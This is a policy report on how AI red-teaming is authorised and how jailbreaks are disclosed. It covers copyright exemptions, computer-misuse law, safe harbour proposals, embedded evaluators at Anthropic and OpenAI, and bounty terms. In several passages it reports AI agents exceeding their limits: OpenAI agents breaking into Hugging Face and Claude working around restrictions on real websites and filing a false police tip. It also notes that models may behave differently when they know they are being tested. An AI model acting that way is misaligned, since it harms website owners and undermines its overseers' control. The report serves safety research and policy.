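Petitions for the next round were due on 24 August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office published its notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October. *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Office reviewed 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions, and that the Register intends to recommend renewing all of those exemptions except one, which concerns the repair of medical devices.

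The security research exemption will probably be renewed. Specter (2026), in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, asked for its renewal, and renewing an exemption is much easier than winning a new one. Weinberg (2026), in *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)*, reports that nobody opposed his request to renew an exemption for people who use other companies' materials in their 3D printers. AI researchers have no exemption of their own to renew, so they would have to prove their case from the beginning.

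The Office has grouped the proposals for new or expanded exemptions, together with the contested medical exemption, into ten classes. Its summary of the proceeding names only one, which covers bypassing software locks to repair devices, so it is unclear from the summary whether any of the ten covers AI research. The full list is in the October notice. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. The renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

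In 2024 the US Copyright Office invited AI researchers to return if they could show that section 1201 was obstructing their work. It also suggested that Congress might be better placed to help, which seems right. An exemption could remove the legal risk under section 1201, but only legislation could also deal with computer-misuse law and account bans.

### Material that is illegal whatever the motive

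Child sexual abuse images are the clearest case in which good intentions do not protect a tester. US federal law makes it a crime to possess them, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of real children, and has no general exception for research. A tester therefore can't lawfully prompt an image generator to see whether it will produce such material. The developer's permission doesn't change this, because a developer can't authorise a crime.

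This leaves a serious gap in safety testing, because nobody can easily confirm that a safeguard works. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting approved AI developers and child-safety organisations run such tests under controlled conditions. This is more sensible than a general defence for research, which would be easy to abuse.

Other laws on dangerous material do consider why someone has it. In the UK, it is an offence to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, but a reasonable excuse is a defence, and academic research can qualify as one. A researcher whose jailbreak produces a weapon recipe is therefore in a different legal position from one who obtains an abuse image, but would still be wise to take advice before keeping the recipe.

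### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The Act has no defence for good-faith research. It also requires permission for the particular kind of access, so it may be stricter than American law after *Van Buren*. In 1999, the House of Lords considered the case of an American Express employee who could open any customer's account on her computer but had permission to open only those assigned to her. It held that permission to see some accounts did not authorise her to see others of the same kind.

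It is unclear how this applies to a jailbreak. A user has permission to send prompts and read answers, so it is hard to argue that an answer the model provides is data she has accessed without authority. A prosecutor would have a much easier case against someone who extracted another customer's conversations. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a statutory defence for researchers who find and report security flaws. A defence limited to security flaws could exclude bias research, as in the United States.

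The European Commission published the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access for testing, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate against those evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find.

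In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone, and they must follow the developer's published disclosure procedure. That procedure can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, but the delay can be longer if publication would materially increase the danger.

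The promise goes further than the 2022 Justice Department policy because it addresses account bans and isn't limited to security flaws. However, it appears to protect only evaluators the developer has accepted, not any member of the public who decides to test a model. It also binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta declined to. National laws against hacking still apply.

### Testing an open-weight model on one's own machine

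Marta's second experiment, on the open-weight model, was legally much simpler than her first. Her university controlled the computers and had given her permission to use them, so there was no unauthorised access. She also had no account for the developer to close. The academics who supported Weiss's petition acknowledged this advantage. They cited Longpre and colleagues, who observed that independent testing was concentrated on Meta's open models because researchers could run them locally without risking a ban. The U.S. Copyright Office found no example of section 1201 hindering research on an open model.

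An open-weight model's licence may still restrict a researcher. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users to intentionally remove safety measures, which appears to cover removing the model's refusals even purely for research. If she broke the licence, Meta could argue that she no longer had permission to copy the model. But that argument depends on whether copyright protects the model's parameters, which the US Copyright Office noted in 2024 was unsettled. Many other open-weight models come with standard open-source licences that contain no such restriction.

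Section 1201 could become more important here if developers begin to encrypt the parameters of models they release. Training a model to refuse is probably not a lock in the legal sense, but encryption is the standard example of one. A researcher who broke the encryption to study how the safeguards work might be able to use the security research exemption if she had acquired the model lawfully and was looking for a security flaw. The exemption would not cover giving other people the software she used, because section 1201 separately bans distributing circumvention tools and the Librarian cannot grant exemptions from that ban.

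## How do developers authorise outside testing?

The law seldom gives researchers permission to attack a hosted model, so they have to get it from the developer. The permission they get depends heavily on who they are. Ordinary customers are usually not allowed to try to defeat a model's safeguards, while six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have office space and company computers at Anthropic.

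### What a permission to test contains

Marta's programme admitted her for cybersecurity only, and her project stopped at that limit. A complete authorisation also specifies which models and accounts she may use, what she must not do, how she stores the outputs, what she has to report and who controls publication. If any of these terms is vague, the developer will probably decide later what it means.

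A developer can open testing to anyone who follows its rules, or it can admit particular people. OpenAI did the latter with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that agreed to examine OpenAI's internal safety tests for six weeks from early December 2026. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each staff member who takes part. The agreement covers a few models, selected tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Other agreements should also require this disclosure, because without it readers can't tell a thorough test from a restricted one.

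*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) sets out a short list of duties for researchers, based on existing rules for security research. Researchers must test only the systems in scope, and must not invade anyone's privacy, disrupt the service or destroy data. They must report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it immediately and delete their copies.

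In ordinary software security, the most sensitive material a tester obtains is often someone's data, but with a language model it may be the model's output. A tester who gets past a biology safeguard has the text it was meant to withhold, and if she deletes that text she loses her evidence. The authorisation should therefore specify where she keeps it and for how long. Attackers target even professional evaluators. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, a credential that lets software use a model, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

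Some evaluators also set reporting rules for themselves. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce promises developers advance notice of conventional security flaws and of the most severe safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks. The policy puts most other problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category.

Developers' control over publication varies. A delay makes the researcher wait to publish and a redaction may remove some of her evidence, but a developer whose approval is required can suppress the finding altogether.

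### The routes compared

Ordinary terms of service rarely allow attacks on safeguards, though Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Developers have the least say over publication when a researcher breaks these terms, because she has agreed to no embargo and can publish what she likes if she is willing to lose her account.

Through researcher access schemes, developers give the applicants they accept free use of a model and sometimes deeper access to it. In the experience of Longpre and colleagues, developers often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. An invited bounty is narrower. The developer chooses the testers and pays them for finding a particular kind of flaw in a particular model, usually on confidential terms.

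Verified access for security professionals, such as OpenAI's arrangement for Astra, lets an approved person use the model for security work, which might include looking for flaws in a client's software. It doesn't necessarily authorise them to attack the model's remaining safeguards.

Government institutes have tested models by agreement since 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes a November 2024 test in which the US and UK institutes examined an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including its resistance to jailbreaks, and published the results. The US institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before and after release. Anthropic argues in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that governments have expertise in intelligence analysis and national security that other testers lack. But the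 US agreements were voluntary, so the government had access only as long as the developers were willing to give it.

| Route | Who may test | What the permission covers | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Any account holder | Ordinary use, usually excluding attacks on safeguards | The researcher, at the risk of losing her account |
| Researcher access scheme | Applicants the developer accepts | The project in the application | Depends on the scheme |
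| Invited bounty | People the developer chooses | One kind of flaw in a named model | Usually the developer |
| Verified security access | Professionals who pass a check | Security work that the model would refuse for others | Depends on the scheme |
| Government institute | The institute's staff | Models before and after release | Depends on the agreement |
| Evaluators inside the company | Named staff of a chosen organisation | Agreed questions, with access to internal information | The evaluator, subject to redactions and sometimes delay or approval |

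Developers have also authorised testing by outsiders who don't fit neatly into any of these rows. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that since GPT-4 the company has given outside laboratories early versions of its models and let them apply their own methods. OpenAI also reported that in the summer of 2025 it and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. A rival has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look hard, but it may also soften its criticism if its own model will be tested next.

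### Where the safe harbour proposal came from

All the routes except the first require the developer to choose the testers. Longpre and colleagues proposed protecting anyone who behaved properly, whether or not the developer had chosen them. The 23 authors included computer scientists, lawyers and Reid Southen, the artist whose accounts Midjourney had closed.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. It found that only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when enforcing rules against them, and it found an appeals process at only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. The paper also reports suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with the most at Midjourney, but withholds most of the details to protect the researchers'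 anonymity.

They also described how fear of reprisal affected research. Some people chose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or waited to see what happened to whoever went first. Others shared their results only with close contacts, which made the work harder to reproduce. These observations came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, so they don't show how common the problem was. The authors acknowledged that the sample left out people whom the risk had deterred altogether, so it may well have understated the effect.

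Some developers already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which gave little assurance to researchers whose findings would embarrass the company. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety. The proposal's summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which accompanied an open letter to AI companies, lists Cohere as another partial exception because it allowed adversarial attacks on its service, though it made no explicit legal promise.

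One of the proposal's two parts is a legal safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue a researcher who follows its disclosure policy. The developer also agrees to treat her work as authorised under computer-misuse law, waives the terms that would forbid it, and makes it known that she acted in good faith if someone else takes her to court. These commitments can't protect her from prosecution.

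A technical safe harbour protects a researcher's account. The developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, hears appeals from people it has suspended, and restores accounts it closed by mistake. It also promises not to restrict research because the results might hurt the company.

The technical promise probably matters more to most researchers, because they are more likely to be banned than sued. The legal promise matters more to those who don't have a university's lawyers to help them or have already received a warning.

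### HackerOne's framework

In January 2026 the bug bounty company HackerOne turned part of this proposal into standard wording that its customers can adopt, called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Adopters agree to recognise good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work (HackerOne, 2026). These commitments cover only systems that the adopter owns or controls.

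Under HackerOne's guidance for customers, the framework covers attempts to bypass safeguards and research into unintended outputs, which older safe harbours often left out. An organisation shouldn't decide unilaterally that somebody acted in bad faith; if the two sides disagree, they should refer to common research practice. It also can't withdraw protection afterwards from work that qualified at the time. These terms address the complaint about sole discretion fairly directly, though the guidance doesn't describe an independent body to settle disputes.

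The framework is closer to a legal safe harbour than a technical one. An exemption from the terms of service should make it harder for a company to justify banning a researcher, but HackerOne lists neither a promise to keep accounts open nor a right of appeal. Adopting the framework also doesn't widen a programme's scope, so a company could display the safe harbour badge while excluding its most important model from the programme.

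It isn't clear who has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for conventional security research by default in new programmes, but customers have to select the AI version themselves. Neither the announcement nor the guidance names any that have. The announcement lists Anthropic, General Motors and the UK Ministry of Defence as HackerOne clients, but this only shows that they use its services. To find out whether a programme has adopted the AI safe harbour, a researcher has to look for the badge on the programme's page.

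### Would malicious users claim the protection?

The main objection to a safe harbour is that criminals would call themselves researchers. To a developer, prompts asking for help with a cyberattack look much the same whoever writes them.

A developer's promise not to sue gives very little help to someone planning a crime. Longpre and colleagues make the protection depend on what a person did, which she may have to justify later in court. She loses it if she kept the flaw secret or used it to hurt someone, and the police can still pursue her. Terms that forbid all testing also deter honest researchers rather than criminals, who would ignore the terms anyway.

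Promising not to suspend accounts is riskier, because suspension is useful largely for its speed. If a developer had to establish bad faith first, an attacker could keep querying the model in the meantime, and the developer could not take back the answers. Longpre and colleagues recognise that distinguishing research from misuse is the hard part of a technical safe harbour, and suggest reviewing researchers in advance or reviewing suspensions afterwards.

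For advance review, they would let universities, nonprofits or a public body decide who gets access. The University of Michigan played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Each institution would have its own API keys, so the developer could trace misuse to the institution responsible. But credentials can be stolen, as METR found, and a developer could choose only friendly institutions. The arrangement also works badly for someone like Southen, who had no university to vouch for him.

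Reviewing suspensions afterwards is fairer to independent researchers. The developer can suspend an account automatically, as it does now, as long as it explains the decision, answers an appeal within a fixed time and restores the account if the research was genuine. Automatic suspension gives an attacker no extra time with the model, but it also interrupts honest work, so appeals need to be fast.

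Rules of conduct make that later review possible. Prompt reporting is better evidence of good faith than a stated purpose, because an attacker who reports her best method will probably no longer be able to use it. She could still report a minor flaw as cover and keep a better one, so a developer should also check whether the account's activity matches the report.

The sensible policy therefore depends on the subject of the research. A developer can promise broadly not to sue, and can rely on appeals for research into bias or misinformation. For research into biological weapons or advanced hacking, it has good reason to check researchers' identities first, because one successful test may produce something dangerous.

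### Evaluators inside the company

A developer knows the identity of evaluators who work inside the company, but they may not be able to see or publish enough for their work to be useful. Their work also covers more than jailbreaks, since many of them study whether a model would deceive or disobey its developer.

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's informal pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic and argues for formal commitments on access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it relied partly on internal documents, written answers and staff interviews that Anthropic provided. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

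Pressure for stronger arrangements for outside testing grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR employees and another researcher were given two days at OpenAI to investigate, later extended to six. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were less reliable than people. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised evaluators employee-like access.

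Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, speak directly to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. It adds that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague in risk assessment. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks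 about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the content. This is a good arrangement for work on safeguards because METR can report that a classifier failed without publishing the weakness, and Anthropic has to consider how a needless redaction will look.

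Few organisations have these terms, however. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers of access. The lowest covers narrow investigations that need Anthropic's approval before publication, and includes SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. In October METR was the only evaluator in the top tier.

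#### Four assessors at OpenAI

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before findings are published. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication.

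The terms differ a good deal among the four. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

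METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one particular kind. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR proposed. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive its full, unredacted findings. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

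Goodfire will use interpretability tools to study models during training. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the main audience for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, so it is more like contract work than outside scrutiny.

Critics said that OpenAI had not delivered what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee outside OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over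 time.

The critics are right about the promise. Whether the access is adequate depends on what is being assessed. Transluce may not need OpenAI's messages to judge whether a deception test is any good. Someone checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules probably does need them, and thezvi notes that none of the four assessments covers whether it does.

#### Who pays

An evaluator that depends on a developer's money may also hesitate to criticise it. METR takes no funding from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, and Transluce is accepting no payment for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Accenture is in a weaker position because Anthropic is paying it to test models and safeguards, though Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc,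 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Even an unpaid evaluator has some reason to be tactful when the developer decides whether to invite it back.

### People who never agreed to the test

A developer can authorise tests of its own systems, but it can't give permission on behalf of anyone else. This mattered less when a model only wrote text. An AI agent can browse the web, fill in forms and run code, so a test of the agent may also intrude into someone else's website.

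In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

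Even a small harm can waste a stranger's time. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

The incidents involving OpenAI's agents are stronger evidence against the idea that a company can keep its tests to itself. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the Hugging Face breach led to further admissions, including one about an Australian government website. California then sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a loss of control.

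Anthropic could authorise the evaluations of its own model, but the owners of the websites had not given their authorisation. An outside researcher would be in no better position. HackerOne's framework excludes systems that the organisation adopting it doesn't control. The organisation promises to support the researcher against third-party claims over authorised research, but this doesn't give her the third party's consent.

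In older security testing, a list of permitted targets mostly restrained the human tester. An AI agent may choose a target nobody anticipated, so the authorisation has to limit what the agent can reach as well as what the researcher may ask it to do. The safest default is a closed environment with copies of websites. If an agent gets out anyway, whoever runs the test should promptly tell the owner of any affected system, even if the damage looks trivial.

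Closed environments make tests less realistic, and Apollo and OpenAI found in earlier work that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them. A developer that needs a live website can build one or use one whose owner agrees to take part.

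## Where can a jailbreak be reported, and what happens to the report?

A researcher who finds a jailbreak has to tell someone who can fix it. For an ordinary software flaw, she would look up the company's disclosure policy, which gives an address for reports and lists the kinds of flaw the company wants to hear about. Most AI companies' policies don't mention AI flaws, and those that mention jailbreaks usually exclude them. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of some of the most dangerous jailbreaks, but only if the researcher keeps them secret. People who have tried to report jailbreaks in other ways have sometimes received no answer.

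### What AI companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. They drew the companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, so the sample ranges from makers of general-purpose models to sellers of data analysis software. They looked for each company's policy on its website, on the main bug bounty platforms and through search engines. Where a policy mentioned AI flaws, they also traced how its wording had changed.

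Of the 264 companies, 96 (36 per cent) had no public channel for reporting a flaw of any kind, and only 48 (18 per cent) mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that make models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8 per cent had no channel. Among data science platforms, 68 per cent had no channel, which may matter less because outsiders have more trouble reaching those products.

Piao and colleagues counted how often policies mentioned each type of flaw and how often they accepted reports of it. Most policies never mention jailbreaks, so the jailbreak figures come from far fewer companies.

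| Type of flaw | Times mentioned | Times accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 |
| Model extraction (copying parts of a model by querying it) | 10 | 9 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in text that an AI system reads) | 14 | 10 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 |
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) | 7 | 1 |

The 27 per cent acceptance rate for jailbreaks is three companies out of eleven, and the 90 per cent rate for model extraction is nine out of ten. If one more company accepted jailbreaks, the jailbreak rate would rise to 36 per cent. With so few companies, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between the two rates is wide enough to take seriously.

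Piao and colleagues think companies readily accept reports of model extraction because extraction threatens the companies' own intellectual property. A jailbreak mostly endangers people outside the company, who have no contract with it and may never learn that its model contributed to harming them.

The companies themselves gave other reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight said the flaws had no demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was normal for a language model, and five said nobody could reproduce it reliably. Google excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and a complete fix may be impossible.

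A jailbreak can cause harm outside the session even though it interferes with nobody's account, for example if the chatbot then explains how to make a nerve agent. The point about sessions makes sense in conventional security, which mainly tries to stop one person from interfering with another's account or data. The difficulty of a complete fix is a good reason not to offer a bounty for every jailbreak, since the company could end up paying for endless variations on one weakness, but it doesn't justify ignoring reports of them.

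The study probably understates how many companies will read a report about a jailbreak. Some companies that exclude AI flaws from their bounties accept reports of them through a separate channel, but don't pay for them. Piao and colleagues tracked policies only up to August 2025, and companies were revising them quickly by then. Seven changed their terms on AI in 2023, and at least twenty did in 2024.

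Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 recorded AI incidents and found that most incidents concerned harmful content, while the policies, like the academic literature, concentrated on technical attacks.

Two thirds of the policies that mention AI offer researchers some form of legal protection, known as a safe harbour, compared with 18 per cent of the others. But a safe harbour normally covers research that follows the policy, so it may not help researchers whose subject the policy excludes.

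### What the reporting forms ask for

Even a company that wants to hear about jailbreaks can make them hard to report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems. Four belong to AI developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google). The others include CERT/CC's form, several public databases of AI incidents, and a format proposed by the OECD that has no public form yet. In summer 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including staff of seven AI developers.

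Many of the researchers interviewed didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or couldn't tell which one applied to the flaw they had found. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Nine provide a way to make a flaw public, and eight coordinate with other organisations.

The figure of nine out of 12 is less encouraging than it sounds, because it includes Anthropic's form for security vulnerabilities, whose terms are very different from those of its jailbreak bounty. Reporting channels also change, and Anthropic has since closed its vulnerability disclosure programme to new reports and now sends people to its public bug bounty.

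Reporting forms range from 7 fields, for OpenAI's bug bounty, to 53 for MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. People who submit reports told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted short forms, while those who receive them wanted detail. To reproduce a jailbreak, a developer needs to know the exact version of the model, its settings, and whether the researcher reached it through the website, the programming interface or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

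Some of the omissions are more serious. Recipients said they need to know whether a flaw is already public so they can decide which reports to handle first, but only CERT/CC and Google ask about this. Only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, although a reporter who attaches such an image as evidence could be committing a crime.

A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models has to report it to each company separately. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to their competitors, even when the competitors' models might well have the same weakness.

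### The bounties for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and criticise the terms of both. Both writers are directly involved in the issue, since Barton-Cooper has tried to report jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. The developers' own pages mostly support their account.

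Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes the company's bounty for biological jailbreaks. Researchers apply, and those Anthropic accepts sign a confidentiality agreement. They get a set of harmful biological questions and free access to the latest model with its live classifiers, then look for a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to those questions.

Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. It grades the answers each jailbreak elicits against an internal rubric and alone decides what qualifies. The bounty programme also lets the company test whether its monitoring detects the attacks.

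Participants may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. The agreement also restricts disclosure of the questions, details of the classifiers and the names of other participants. Anthropic may use and publish the data from participants' work indefinitely.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a participant in either company's bounty could warn another developer that its model has the same weakness. Anthropic's wording seems to rule this out without consent, because it forbids disclosing a jailbreak to anyone outside the programme, which would include OpenAI.

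In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biological bounty into a permanent private programme that researchers can apply to at any time. It doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 and may pay less for partial success. This partly meets Barton-Cooper and Gleave's demand for year-round programmes, though they also want these to cover dangers besides biology. Accepted applicants must sign a confidentiality agreement. According to the terms Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, it covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

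Both companies also run public bounties, but these exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) launched one in March for safety problems such as attacks that hijack a customer's AI agent. OpenAI may make exceptions for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy, but this probably won't help many people with jailbreaks to report, because jailbreaks seldom have such a remedy.

The May 2026 policy for Anthropic's public bounty also excludes jailbreaks, but it gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the private bounties has nowhere to safely disclose a jailbreak that helps with biological or chemical weapons. Such a researcher can send it to Anthropic, but it is less certain that this is safe, because the company's promise not to sue protects research that follows the policy,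 and the programme doesn't cover jailbreaks.

Anthropic is more open about jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It set up a separate programme for reporting these in Fable 5, around the time it restored the model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other affected developers. They receive no payment.

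These terms are close to ordinary coordinated disclosure. They also resemble Anthropic's rules for conventional security flaws, under which the company supports researchers' right to publish and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to want some secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that an attacker could use a published jailbreak before the developer fixes it. A fix may also be incomplete, in which case the original jailbreak would help an attacker find a variation that still works. This may be why Anthropic's restrictions continue after a fix.

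Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks reflects the same concern. Its score for how easily an attacker could obtain a technique is highest if the technique is already public and zero if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential.

Publication also helps users of a hosted model less than it helps people who run their own software. When a researcher publishes a flaw in a web server, administrators can check their machines and install the update, but someone who uses Claude or ChatGPT through a website can do neither. The biological questions also need protection because publishing them would show readers which knowledge the developer most wants to guard and would make the questions less useful in later tests.

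All this justifies withholding prompts, dangerous answers and test questions, in some cases permanently, but not stopping a participant from saying, after a repair, that she found a universal jailbreak and how long the company took to fix it. Customers and governments would learn something from that about how well the safeguards work and how quickly the developer responds, while an attacker would learn very little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this division, with exceptions that would let researchers notify governments and other affected developers.

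They also argue that excessive secrecy encourages the leaks it is meant to prevent. A researcher who won't sign a confidentiality agreement can post her jailbreak on social media, and many do. They report that Anthropic has warned that someone might sell a jailbreak on a black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels. Some readers of Hacker News, a technology forum, objected to the agreement for OpenAI's earlier biological bounty. One said that the work was in his field but that signing was a lot to ask. These comments suggest that some capable testers stay away, but they are too few to show how many.

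Confidential bounties are also common in conventional security, where people have made similar complaints. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign a confidentiality agreement to point out an organisation's faults, especially when they might not be paid.

Anthropic allows publication for cyber jailbreaks but forbids it for biological ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this is due to outside pressure, because the US government's action against Fable 5 gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it could handle cyber reports well. The timing supports their explanation. But there is also a difference in how quickly people can respond to the two threats. Software owners can usually patch a flaw that a jailbroken model finds, whereas there is no equally quick defence against a new pathogen. That difference could justify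 stricter limits on technical detail in biology, but not a ban on reporting that a weakness existed.

### Reports that go elsewhere

Google offers neither a private bounty nor an open programme for jailbreaks of its models, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google has said that these problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and it prefers people to report them through the tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this reasoning, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

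They also tried the reporting tools. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and using it produced no acknowledgement. Another is a form for reporting unlawful content, with a warning that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Both are reasonable for a customer who has received an offensive reply, but neither has a place to describe a method, so a researcher with a universal jailbreak can report only the individual answers it produced.

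SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes problems with its models from its bounty and gives an email address for reporting them instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, attaching screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence. If a company records that it knew about a danger, someone harmed later could use the record to argue that the company was negligent. They cite legal scholars who gave a similar warning in 2024. But an unanswered email could just as easily mean that nobody is checking the inbox.

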